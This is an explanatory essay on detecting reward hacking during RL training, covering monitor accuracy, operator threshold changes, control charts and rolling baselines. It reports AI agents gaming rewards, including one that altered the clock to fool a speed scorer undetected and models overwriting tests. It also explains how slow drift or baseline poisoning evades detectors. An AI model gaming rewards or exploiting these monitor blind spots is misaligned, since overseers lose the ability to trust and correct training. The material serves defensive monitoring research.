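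*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tests both on Qwen3-4B, with ten runs per setting. In the coding environment, the researchers first simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by randomly flipping correct labels. Models trained with more accurate monitors were better at coding after training. This result doesn't isolate the harm from false positives, because a less accurate monitor also misses more hacks.

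Realistic monitors did worse than their accuracy suggested. These monitors were a probe, which reads the model's internal activity, and a language-model judge, each with a threshold set for 5% false positives on validation data. Most runs they penalized still ended in hacking. The simulated 70% and 90% monitors matched or beat them, even when the realistic monitor had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors made random errors, so they lacked the consistent blind spots that a model can exploit in a real monitor.

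The paper's reward figures show why the threshold matters here. As in the SimHack runs, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the published calculation fits a penalty of 3. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

$$\text{honest: } 0.5 + 3p - 3f, \qquad \text{hacking: } 3.5 - 3s.$$

With the paper's solve rate of about 35% and a 90%-accurate monitor, honesty earns 1.25 and hacking 0.8. With a 70%-accurate monitor, the same formulas give 0.65 for honesty and 1.4 for hacking. Honesty pays better whenever

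$$s - f > 1 - p,$$

which means that sensitivity has to exceed the false positive rate by at least 65 percentage points. Suppose an operator raises the threshold, and false positives fall from 5% to 0.5% while sensitivity falls from 85% to 53%. The gap shrinks from 80 points to 52.5, and hacking becomes the better bet. This assumes random errors and programs that always compile, but it shows how a change that makes the alarms look much cleaner can reverse the incentive.

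The experimental results are consistent with this. The researchers tested probe false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, with penalties of different sizes. Light or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all. The model did not need to learn to evade the monitor, because hacking still earned enough reward despite the occasional penalty.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, but when the penalty was twice the correctness reward and proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. Screening with a probe stopped the model from learning to disguise its internal activity, but the model could still hack in ways the probe had never recognized. Screening with a judge did not help.

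The paper recommends accepting more false positives in exchange for higher sensitivity. In its medical chat environment, combining a lower threshold with easier problems and a more capable judge reduced flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole, without reducing performance. But no method in the paper fully prevented hacking in every environment without hurting performance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier study, reported somewhat more encouraging results. Its best interventions achieved performance comparable to training without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking.

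### What operators can change

Operators who want fewer false alarms have several options, and they give up different things.

| Change | Effect on the workload | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Removes the lowest-scoring alarms | Hacks that score between the old threshold and the new one |
| Require persistence | Ignores isolated spikes | A signal that crosses the threshold only now and then |
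| Mute a category | Removes every alarm of one type | All real problems of that type, however common they become |
| Refresh the baseline | Treats recent behavior as normal | Problems already present in the recent data |
| Sample fewer rollouts | Cuts real and false alarms in the same proportion | Rare hacks, which take longer to turn up |
| Dismiss flags more readily | Shortens each review | Real problems that resemble familiar false ones |

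When the monitor is a language model, raising the threshold gives operators only coarse control over the number of alarms. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, so moving the threshold from 4 to 7 may change very little. An operator who still gets too many alarms may mute or dismiss them instead.

Requiring a metric to stay over its threshold for several steps before an alarm fires can be very effective against random noise. If the metric crosses its threshold by chance on 5% of steps, and the steps are independent, any three consecutive steps will all cross only 0.0125% of the time. But a weak hack that pushes the metric over its threshold on 20% of steps will produce three crossings in a row only 0.8% of the time. The remaining alarms are much more likely to be real, but the rule also removes almost all of the alarms that would have caught a hack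 while it was still weak.

Checking only a sample of rollouts doesn't improve precision. If the operator checks 10% of the million rollouts, the monitor should raise about 85 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so 1.7% of alarms are still real. The workload falls by 90%, but collecting the same number of real alarms takes ten times as many rollouts.

Which alarms an operator mutes depends on how they define each category. For *HACKTRACE*, an outside annotator checked 305 labeled rollouts and disagreed with nine of the labels. Five of the nine disagreements involved edits that broke the test file or changed its expected outputs, which the annotator did not count as shortcuts. An operator who took the same view might mute alarms for all edits to test files, and would then get no alarm if the model began overwriting tests to earn reward.

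Dismissing alarms is the hardest change to see afterward because it leaves every setting as it was. METR (2026) gives an example from its own security, in which attackers stole a key to one of its AI accounts in March 2026 and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Staff missed it partly because they were "very acclimated to getting lots of weird rate limit and API errors", many of them spurious. A usage dashboard that did not show rate-limited requests to everyone and the lack of a spending limit on the free credits also contributed. METR later expanded its monitoring, added spending alerts where it could and worked to remove noisy alerts.

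### Why the adjustments tend to run one way

Operators have to deal with every false alarm, but they may never discover some of the misses. In the worked example, the monitor produces 333 false alarms for every miss, and the ratio operators see is even higher if some misses go undiscovered.

The checking process can have the same bias. While Transluce was refining its judge for coding sessions, it had a second language model argue against every flag marked severe and decide whether to overturn it. Sessions without a severe flag were not reviewed this way, although the team also compared the judge with a small hand-labeled set, which can reveal misses. This approach was sensible for a study designed to avoid overstating severe misbehavior. Applied repeatedly to a training alarm, it would mostly make the monitor flag less.

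A simple calculation shows where this can lead. It is an illustration and does not rest on any developer's records. Let each false alarm raise the threshold $\theta$ by one unit, and let each discovered miss lower it by $m$ units. Operators discover a share $q$ of misses. If $F(\theta)$ is the number of false alarms per rollout and $M(\theta)$ the number of misses per rollout, the average change in the threshold per rollout is

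$$F(\theta) - m\,q\,M(\theta).$$

The threshold settles where the false alarm rate equals $m$ times $q$ times the miss rate. For it to stay at the setting in the worked example, $mq$ would have to be 333. If operators discovered one miss in ten ($q = 0.1$), each discovery would have to lower the threshold 3,330 times as far as a false alarm raises it ($m = 3{,}330$).

The next table uses $m = 100$ and keeps the hacking rate at 0.1%. It assumes that the scores of honest and hacking rollouts follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 5% false positive rate gives 85% sensitivity.

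| Share of misses discovered | False positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 76% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.47% | 53% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.07% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.009% | 14% | 62% |

As $q$ approaches zero, the threshold keeps rising. Precision, the figure operators can easily calculate, improves with each row of the table, while the monitor catches fewer hacks.

The calculation assumes that operators react to every false alarm, that the size of their reactions never changes, and that hacking stays equally common and equally easy to discover. More hacking would counteract the effect of false alarms on the threshold. If the hacking rate rose to 1% and operators discovered 10% of misses, the threshold would settle about where it does in the top row. So the process can correct itself, but only after operators discover enough of the new hacks that the monitor missed.

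Other things would break the pattern more quickly. Operators can plant hacks as tests to find misses without waiting for an accident. One serious miss may lead to a complete redesign, much as METR expanded its monitoring after the theft. Operators may also stop raising the threshold once they have time to handle the alarms, though under that rule they would still raise it for a larger run. If scores have a maximum, the threshold cannot rise above it.

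### When a higher threshold finds more hacks

Limited review time can be a good reason to raise the threshold. If a team can read only 1,000 flags from the million rollouts, then at the original threshold it would read a random 1,000 of the 50,800 flags and find about 17 hacks. At the threshold from the 1% row, the monitor raises only about 1,000 flags, so the team can read them all and find about 300 hacks, even though the monitor's sensitivity has fallen from 85% to 30%.

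The number of hacks that people confirm is what matters for a small team, and the lower threshold does much worse by that measure. But the higher threshold's advantage depends on real hacks scoring higher than honest rollouts, and some kinds of hack consistently don't. In one MALT transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0.

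## Why does a higher threshold cost more on a slow change than on a sudden one?

A higher threshold makes a detector slower as well as less sensitive. A monitor that misses a hack at one step may catch a similar one fifty steps later, but training keeps rewarding the hack in the meantime. The added delay depends on how the hacking grows and on whether the detector uses past data. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection and have worked on it since factories began using control charts in the 1920s and 1930s.

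Take a signal $x_t$ from a training run, such as the share of rollouts that a monitor flags at step $t$. While nothing is wrong, it varies around an average $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. These two numbers are the baseline, which stays fixed throughout this section (the next one covers baselines that move with the data). It is convenient to measure the signal in standard deviations (SD) from its normal average:

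$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

The average of $z_t$ moves away from 0 at some unknown step, and the detector should raise an alarm soon afterward. The average run length is the mean number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a change to the alarm, counting the step of the alarm, so it is at least 1. Raising the threshold increases both the average run length and the detection delay.

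### Checking one step at a time

The simplest detector is the Shewhart chart, which compares each new value with a threshold $h$ and ignores everything before it. A one-sided version raises an alarm at the first step where $z_t > h$. If the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and independent between steps, the average run length and the delay after a jump of $\delta$ SD are

$$\text{run length} = \frac{1}{Q(h)}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{1}{Q(h-\delta)},$$

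where $Q(a)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $a$. The table uses these formulas to show what happens when an operator raises the threshold from 3 to 4 SD. It is an illustration, with no data from a real run.

| Change in the signal | Steps to alarm, threshold 3 | Steps to alarm, threshold 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average run length) | 741 | 31,574 | 43 times |
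| Jump of 1 SD | 44 | 741 | 17 times |
| Jump of 2 SD | 6.3 | 44 | 7 times |
| Jump of 3 SD | 2.0 | 6.3 | 3 times |
| Jump of 5 SD | 1.02 | 1.19 | 1.2 times |

Raising the threshold from 3 SD to 4 SD cuts false alarms by a factor of 43. It barely affects detection of a 5 SD jump, because the new average is above both thresholds. After a 1 SD jump, the average is still 2 SD below the old threshold and 3 SD below the new one, so an alarm needs a large random fluctuation on top of the change. The higher threshold lowers the chance of an alarm within 100 steps of that jump from 90% to 13%.

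An operator who tested the new threshold with obvious hacks would therefore conclude that it had almost no downside. The Shewhart chart is good at catching such hacks. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe a proof that, for a given false alarm rate, it maximizes the chance of detecting a change at the step when it occurs. They also note that it discards past observations that could reveal a small change, a weakness they call "information loss".

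### Adding up small deviations

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some of that information. It starts at $Z_0 = 0$ and combines each new value with the previous average:

$$Z_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

The alarm goes off when $Z_t$ exceeds

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\left[1-(1-\lambda)^{2t}\right]},$$

where the square root is the standard deviation of $Z_t$ and $L$ sets how strict the limit is. With $\lambda = 1$ this is a Shewhart chart, and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the past more weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, averaging cuts the noise to a third of its original size after the first few steps. A lasting jump of 1 SD in the signal then moves the average by three of its own standard deviations.

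CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. Its one-sided form is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $C_t > h$. (This $h$ is a limit on the total, so it isn't comparable with a Shewhart threshold.) At each step, the software adds the new deviation, subtracts an allowance $k$, and resets the total to zero if it has gone negative. The allowance keeps the total low under normal conditions, and the reset prevents a long quiet period from offsetting later evidence. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university slides, gives the best choice as $k = \delta/2$ for a jump of size $\delta$.

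The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with fifteen readings. The average is normally 50, with an SD of 5, and rises by about 1.3 SD from the eighth reading on. No reading goes outside the 3 SD limits, so the Shewhart chart never raises an alarm. A CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ rises from 0.14 before the change to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it alarms on the fifth reading after the change.

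CUSUM can also estimate when the change began, using the last time the total was zero. In this example, that was the first reading, so the estimate would be six readings too early. An operator who used it to pick a checkpoint would discard some good training, but that is safer than keeping a checkpoint from after the change began.

The same chapter compares average delays for two-sided charts, which check for both rises and falls:

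| Jump | Shewhart, limits at 3 SD | EWMA, $\lambda = 0.2$ | CUSUM, $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average run length) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

EWMA and CUSUM raise fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still catch a jump of 1 SD about four times as fast, though they are slightly slower on the largest jump. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for short production runs, which may resemble training more closely. For upward shifts of 1% to 5%, an EWMA cut the delay by about 15% to 40% in the noisier cases. For shifts of 10% or more, the two charts had essentially equal delays.

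### The shortest possible delay

CUSUM began as a heuristic. Page proposed it in 1954, along with the idea of measuring false alarms by the mean time until one occurs. The proof that it was close to the best possible method came from Lorden in 1971, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, recount. Lorden considered every detector with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ and judged each by its worst-case average delay, over all possible times for the change and all possible histories before it. As $\gamma$ becomes large, the shortest delay that any detector can achieve is approximately

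$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I},$$

and CUSUM achieves it. Here $I$ is the average information per step, defined as the KL divergence of the signal's distribution after the change from its distribution before. For a jump of $\delta$ SD in Gaussian noise, $I = \delta^2/2$.

The formula can be understood by treating detection as collecting evidence. Each observation contributes its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the value is after the change than before it. For a Gaussian jump this is $\delta(z_t - \delta/2)$, which averages $-I$ before the change and $+I$ afterward. CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every step and alarms when any test has collected enough evidence. Lorden showed that if each test has at most a $1/\gamma$ chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length of the combined procedure is at least $\gamma$. Keeping each test's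 chance that low requires $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence, which take about $\ln\gamma / I$ steps to collect at $I$ units per step.

Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, not only in the limit of rare false alarms. The proof applies to independent observations with known distributions before and after the change, as Moustakides notes in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*.

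The minimum detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so making false alarms rarer adds little delay when each step is informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to language models and estimates 3.5 units of information per token for its signal. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens, and reducing the rate to one per 10,000 would add only another 1.3. But the delay is also inversely proportional to the information per step, so it is large for faint changes, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) points out.

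Raising the Shewhart threshold from 3 to 4 SD made the run length between false alarms 43 times longer. A CUSUM needs another $\ln 43 \approx 3.75$ units of evidence to get the same increase. If it is tuned to a jump of 1 SD, it gains half a unit per step and detects the jump about 7.5 steps later, compared with almost 700 steps later for the Shewhart chart. For a jump of 0.1 SD, the same reduction in false alarms delays detection by about 750 steps with a suitably tuned CUSUM and about 20,000 with a Shewhart chart. Even the best detector therefore has a longer added delay for a small change than for a large one, but using past data avoids most of it.

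### A steady drift

Reward hacking that spreads through a run is likely to raise the average gradually rather than in a single jump followed by a plateau. Suppose the average rises by 0.01 SD at every step. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) study this kind of change in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, with examples from aircraft engines that wear out gradually.

If the drift is $c$ SD per step, the average is $ci$ after $i$ steps, and that step contributes $c^2i^2/2$ units of evidence on average. The total after $t$ steps is about $c^2t^3/6$. Setting this equal to $\ln\gamma$ gives the approximate delay of a detector that accumulates evidence for a drift:

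$$t \approx \left(\frac{6\ln\gamma}{c^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With one false alarm per million steps, $\ln\gamma = 13.8$ and the delay is about 94 steps. Allowing only one per ten million raises $\ln\gamma$ to 16.1 and the delay to about 99.

A Shewhart chart needs a threshold of 4.75 SD for one false alarm per million steps and 5.20 SD for one per ten million. On step $i$ of the drift, its chance of an alarm is $Q(h - ci)$, so its average delay is

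$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\;\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl[1-Q(h-ci)\bigr].$$

This comes to about 263 steps for the lower threshold and 308 for the higher one. (A quicker approximation, which adds up the alarm chances until they total one, gives about 280 and 325.)

| Detector | One false alarm per million steps | One per ten million | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulates evidence for a drift | 94 steps | 99 steps | 5 steps |
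| Shewhart | 263 steps | 308 steps | 45 steps |

The same reduction in false alarms delays the Shewhart chart's detection by nine times as many steps, so the added delay depends on the type of detector as well as on the threshold. The 45-step delay follows almost directly from the drift rate, because the threshold rises by 0.45 SD and the signal drifts by 0.01 SD per step. If the drift were ten times slower, the added delay would be about 450 steps.

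In the earlier case of 256 rollouts per step, one SD of sampling noise is 3.1 percentage points if about half of the rollouts pass, so the pass rate rises by only 0.03 points per step. If the whole rise comes from hacking, training will have rewarded about 350 hacks by the time the accumulating detector raises an alarm, and about 2,800 by the time the Shewhart chart does. The stricter setting adds about 40 hacks with the accumulating detector and about 1,000 with the Shewhart chart.

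A real run may also end before the alarm goes off. The SimHack runs averaged about 232 steps. If the drift began at the first step of a run that long, the Shewhart chart would have a 22% chance of catching it at the lower threshold and a 6% chance at the higher one. The accumulating detector would almost always catch it at either threshold.

### Published results for drifting signals

Control-chart researchers have calculated detection delays for drifts since at least the early 1990s. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), for example, covers Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts. Zou, Liu and Wang compared five kinds of chart in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (2009) and noted that most methods target sudden jumps, although drifts are common in industry.

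*Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, Knoth's manual for a statistics program, reproduces some of their figures. With an average run length of about 1,730 steps and a drift of 0.01 SD per step, a CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ takes 56.9 steps to detect the drift. The cube-root formula overestimates this delay at about 76 steps, probably because a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ guarantees a run length of at least $\gamma$, and a carefully chosen lower threshold can achieve the same run length. The 94 steps in the example above are therefore probably somewhat too many as well. A one-sided Shewhart chart with the same run length of 1,730 would take about 115 steps, twice as long as the CUSUM.

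The CUSUM in these figures doesn't have to be designed for a drift, but its allowance $k$ affects the delay. With $k = 0.75$, which suits a jump of 1.5 SD, the delay rises from 56.9 to 69.3 steps. At a drift of 0.001 SD per step, the delay is 231 steps with $k = 0.25$ and 317 with $k = 0.75$. At 1 SD per step, the larger allowance gives the shorter delay, 3.5 steps compared with 4.6.

EWMA charts have the same trade-off. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reproduces the figures below from a 1991 paper by Gan. All three charts have an average run length of 500.

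| Drift per step | $\lambda = 0.676$ | $\lambda = 0.242$ | $\lambda = 0.047$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 SD | 289 steps | 231 steps | 185 steps |
| 0.01 SD | 82 steps | 61 steps | 53 steps |
| 0.1 SD | 17 steps | 14 steps | 15 steps |
| 1 SD | 4.1 steps | 4.3 steps | 5.3 steps |

The chart that gives past data the most weight detects the slowest drift 104 steps earlier than the chart that gives it the least, and detects the fastest drift only about one step later. An operator who increases $\lambda$ to make an EWMA respond faster could therefore detect slow changes much later, even if the false alarm rate stays the same.

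Cao and colleagues advise against monitoring the change from one step to the next. This turns a steady drift into a constant jump, but the differences have an average of only $c$ and twice the variance of the original signal. In the example above, a CUSUM for a jump applied to these differences, as if they were independent, would need about 550,000 steps to detect the drift instead of 94. rlwatch's 50-step rule for the mean reward has a similar weakness because it compares each value only with the previous one.

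### How well do training runs fit the theory?

The calculations above assume independent noise, but consecutive training steps use nearly the same model, so a random change in its behavior can persist for several steps. Suppose the correlation between neighboring steps is 0.5 and fades geometrically with distance. The variance of a long sum is then three times as large as with independent noise. A CUSUM with $k = 0.25$ and a threshold chosen for one false alarm per million steps would raise one about every thousand steps. The average run length of a Shewhart chart would not get shorter, because the chart does not add up noise across steps.

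This is a disadvantage of accumulating detectors. An operator who installed one with the textbook threshold would probably get many false alarms and might then raise the threshold too far or turn the detector off.

Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM for dependent data, which evaluates each value given the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, its delay is still about $\ln\gamma / I$. In the drift example, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the information per step to about a third and lengthen the delay from 94 to about 135 steps, still far shorter than the Shewhart chart's delay. To use this version, the developer would first have to estimate the correlation from ordinary runs.

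Smoothing also makes nearby points on a curve correlated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* smooths its noisy training curves before dating the onset of hacking, which is sensible when the run is already over. But running a CUSUM on a smoothed curve as if its points were independent would count some of the same evidence several times.

Uncertainty about the baseline also hurts accumulating detectors more than Shewhart charts. An average over 20 independent steps, the length of rlwatch's baseline for reward variance, has a standard error of 0.22 SD. If the estimate is too low by that amount, later values look slightly high. The average run length would fall from 1,730 to roughly 140 steps for the CUSUM with $k = 0.25$, but only to about 810 for the comparable Shewhart chart. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, a drift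 of 0.01 SD per step takes 22 extra steps to make up the difference.

A longer baseline period would reduce this error, but the normal level can itself move during training. In one run in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a penalty based on a probe fully suppressed reward hacking, so every flag the probe raised was a false positive. The model's internal representations still drifted throughout the run, and the flags fell to nearly zero. Tests on known hacks indicated that the probe would probably also misclassify later hacks. A detector with a fixed baseline would have needed a larger rise in flags to raise an alarm at the same threshold. This run penalized flagged rollouts, so there might be less drift with a probe that only observes.

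Not knowing the direction of the change matters much less. Watching for both rises and falls at the same overall false alarm rate means halving the rate in each direction. In the example with one false alarm per million steps, that adds about 1.5 steps to the accumulating detector's delay and 14 to the Shewhart chart's. Watching 100 metrics, with each allowed a hundredth of the false alarms, would add about 9 steps for the accumulating detector and 86 for the Shewhart chart.

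Having at least one metric that responds to the hack is much more important. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that sycophancy barely moves KL divergence. When a hack barely moves a metric, the information per step is close to zero, and the detection delay is very long at any threshold that keeps false alarms rare.

The steady drift is also an assumption, and a higher threshold would delay detection less if the signal surged. Suppose the signal starts very small and grows by 5% per step, as hacking might when each success makes the next more likely. The Shewhart chart then raises an alarm when the average is about 4.3 SD above normal and rising by about 0.2 SD per step. That rise is still smaller than the noise, so this counts as slow exploitation, but the stricter threshold now delays the alarm by only about two steps instead of 45. A detector designed for this pattern would raise an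 alarm nearly 20 steps earlier than the Shewhart chart, and the stricter setting would delay it by one or two steps. The long delays occur when the signal is still growing slowly as it approaches the threshold, or when hacking levels off just below it.

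## What does a rolling baseline do to a slow change?

A fixed baseline causes false alarms in reinforcement learning because successful training changes the metrics. Suppose a model passes 20% of its attempts during the baseline steps, with 256 rollouts per step. The sampling noise has an SD of 2.5 percentage points, so a threshold 3 SD above the baseline is 27.5%. If the model learns to pass 60% without reward hacking, its pass rate is 16 SD above the baseline, and the detector alarms at almost every step for the rest of the run.

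*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, gives an example from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Software checked the largest model's loss against fixed limits every 30 minutes. It sent a notification if five losses in a row were above 0.95 and the largest was above 0.99. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase of pretraining. The developers then changed the mix of training data, and the average rose to 1.10 over the next 100 steps and was still 0.98 at the end of the second phase. With the same limits, the software would have sent notifications through much of that phase because of this deliberate change. The developers note that the limits need retuning whenever the range of the loss shifts.

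A fixed limit can also become too loose. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a limit of 1.0 on the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the current data push on the model's weights. If the norm averages 0.8 early in training, the limit catches a value of 1.2, but if the average later falls to 0.2, a value of 0.9 still passes even though it is far above normal.

Training alarms usually compare a metric with a rolling baseline of its recent values. rlwatch compares KL divergence with its last 100 steps, and *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) counts a gradient norm as a spike when it is more than seven standard deviations from the mean of the last 1,000. *K2-V2* (2025) scores each loss against recent losses. These rules are good at finding sudden spikes, which is what most of their users want.

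### The gap stops growing

Suppose the signal's average rises by $s$ SD per step, so that it is $st$ at step $t$, and the baseline is the mean of the previous $W$ steps. The baseline is then

$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} s(t-j) = st - \frac{s(W+1)}{2},$$

and the average gap between the signal and the baseline is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{s(W+1)}{2}.$$

The gap grows until the ramp fills the window, then stays constant however long the ramp continues. With a fixed baseline, the gap would be $st$ and would eventually pass any threshold.

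For $W = 100$, the gap is $50.5s$. With a threshold of 3 SD, any drift slower than about 0.059 SD per step keeps the average gap below the threshold. Drift just under that rate would still move the signal by nearly 30 SD over 500 steps. With one SD at 3.1 percentage points, as before, that is a rise of about 90 points, so a model could go from passing almost nothing to passing almost everything without the average gap reaching the threshold.

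This is less of a problem than it sounds, because noise can still trigger alarms. At a drift of 0.05 SD per step, the average gap is 2.5 SD, so an upward fluctuation of half an SD is enough for an alarm, which happens on about one step in three. The rule is much weaker at 0.01 SD per step, where the alarm rate levels off at about one step in 150, compared with one in 700 when nothing is changing. At that rate, a run of 232 steps, the average length in SimHack, would produce only one or two alarms, and they would look like isolated noise. Requiring three crossings in a row would remove nearly all of them.

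### The ramp inflates the standard deviation

Many rolling rules also recompute the standard deviation from the window. A steady ramp spreads out the values in the window, so the estimate of normal noise grows along with the signal. The ramp alone gives the window a variance of $s^2(W^2-1)/12$. With the ordinary noise added, the average score is approximately

$$\frac{s(W+1)/2}{\sqrt{1+s^2(W^2-1)/12}}.$$

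As $s$ increases, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and $s$ cancels out. The score levels off at $\sqrt{3(W+1)/(W-1)}$, which is about 1.75 for a window of 100 steps, so no steady ramp, however steep, can keep the average score above that.

The table shows how often each version of the rule would raise an alarm once the ramp has filled the window. It assumes a 100-step window, a threshold of 3 and independent Gaussian noise. The figures in the last column are approximate.

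| Drift per step | Average gap | Alarms with a fixed SD | Average score with a recomputed SD | Alarms with a recomputed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 step in 700 | 0 | 1 step in 540 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.5 SD | 1 in 150 | 0.5 | 1 in 170 |
| 0.025 SD | 1.3 SD | 1 in 24 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.05 SD | 2.5 SD | 1 in 3 | 1.4 | 1 in 230 |
| 0.1 SD | 5.1 SD | Almost every step | 1.7 | 1 in 23,000 |

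With a recomputed SD, a drift of 0.1 SD per step produces far fewer alarms than no drift, so an operator who judged the run by its alarm count would think it was unusually healthy.

This applies only after the ramp has filled the window. Early on, most of the window holds normal data, so the mean and SD are close to their old values and a steep ramp stands out. A rise of 1 SD per step pushes the average score past 4 within five steps. But once the ramp takes up about a third of the window, the average score can no longer reach 3, whatever the slope.

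A drift of 0.1 SD per step has roughly a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm in its first 70 steps, and it raises about three on average. After that, the detector rarely fires, even though the signal keeps climbing. rlwatch would show the user only the first of these alarms because it suppresses repeats for 100 steps, and by the end of that period the ramp would have filled the window. A single alarm followed by silence looks like a false positive, so the user could reasonably dismiss it and would probably not see another.

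Other formulas have the same problem. *K2-Horizon* and *K2-V2* use a rolling median and the median absolute deviation from it, which a few extreme values barely affect. But on a steady ramp, the signal stays the same distance ahead of its rolling median, so the typical deviation is as large as the current one. The *K2-Horizon* score would level off at $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, and it must exceed 5 to count as a spike. The ZClip score, which uses exponential averages, would level off near 1, below its default threshold of 2.5.

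Kumar and colleagues add a reduced version of a spike to the baseline average, because adding the full spike would inflate later thresholds and make the method less sensitive, while leaving it out would bias the average downward. The reduction protects the baseline from values the detector has flagged, but most of a slow ramp goes unflagged and enters the average at full size.

Accelerating growth is easier to catch than a steady ramp, because the latest values are further above the rest of the window. In the earlier S-shaped example, the odds of hacking grow by about 5% per step. With a 100-step window and a recomputed SD, the average score reaches about 2.9 when 5% to 10% of the rollouts hack, and ordinary noise would then trigger an alarm within a few steps. If the odds grew by only 1% per step, the score would peak at about 2. A rolling baseline therefore makes steady or very slowly accelerating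 growth much harder to detect, but has a fairly small effect on detecting a surge.

### How long should the baseline remember?

A longer window widens the gap between the metric and its baseline. Lengthening the window from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers the slowest drift that reaches a 3 SD threshold on average from 0.059 to 0.006 SD per step, provided the SD stays fixed. But honest learning at that rate would reach the threshold too. The gap depends on the speed of a change, not its cause, so a window short enough to absorb honest progress also absorbs hacking that moves the metric at the same speed.

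The longest window is the run's whole history. If the drift starts at the first step, the mean of all earlier steps is $st/2$, so the gap is also $st/2$ and keeps growing. With a drift of 0.05 SD per step, the average gap would reach 3 SD after 120 steps. It would take 60 steps with a fixed baseline and would never reach 3 SD with a 100-step window. This advantage over the shorter window disappears if the software also recomputes the SD from the whole history, because the score then levels off at about 1.7 again. A long stretch of normal data before the drift would delay this leveling off.

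Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, worked out how much a detector's memory of past data protects it against an attacker trying to shift its baseline. Their detector accepts any data point within a radius $r$ of the mean of past data. The attacker's best strategy is to place each new point at the edge of the accepted region, which pulls the mean in the chosen direction and moves the region with it.

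If the detector keeps all its data and starts with $n$ normal points, then $i$ attack points can shift the mean by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. If it keeps a fixed number $n$ of points and replaces old ones as new ones arrive, the shift is $i/n$ radii under two common rules for choosing which point to replace. With $n = 100$, shifting the mean by three radii takes 300 attack points with the fixed window and at least 1,900 with the full history. Kloft and Laskov nevertheless consider keeping the full history unrealistic, because a detector has to be able to adjust when normal behavior changes.

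They also found a much more reassuring limit. If the attacker controls only a share $\nu$ of the new data, and the normal data stay centered where they were, the average shift with a fixed window can never exceed

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, no matter how long the attack lasts. This is 0.05 for a 5% share and 1 for a 50% share. A baseline built from individual rollouts could therefore hold up well while hacks are rare. The protection fades as hacking spreads, and the assumption that normal data stay put is a poor fit for a model that is still learning. It also doesn't carry over to a baseline built from per-step averages, since a slow hack can affect the average at every step.

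### The boiling frog attack

The best experimental evidence on slowly contaminated baselines comes from computer networks. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors a network's main links for sudden floods of traffic. The detector learns normal traffic patterns from one week of data and flags large departures from them the next week. It then learns again from the new week's data, excluding anything it flagged.

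An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network can send junk traffic along it beforehand, so that large swings on that route look normal. In the version called a boiling frog attack, the attacker starts with a little junk and adds more every week. Each week's detector lets most of the junk through, so it becomes part of the next week's baseline.

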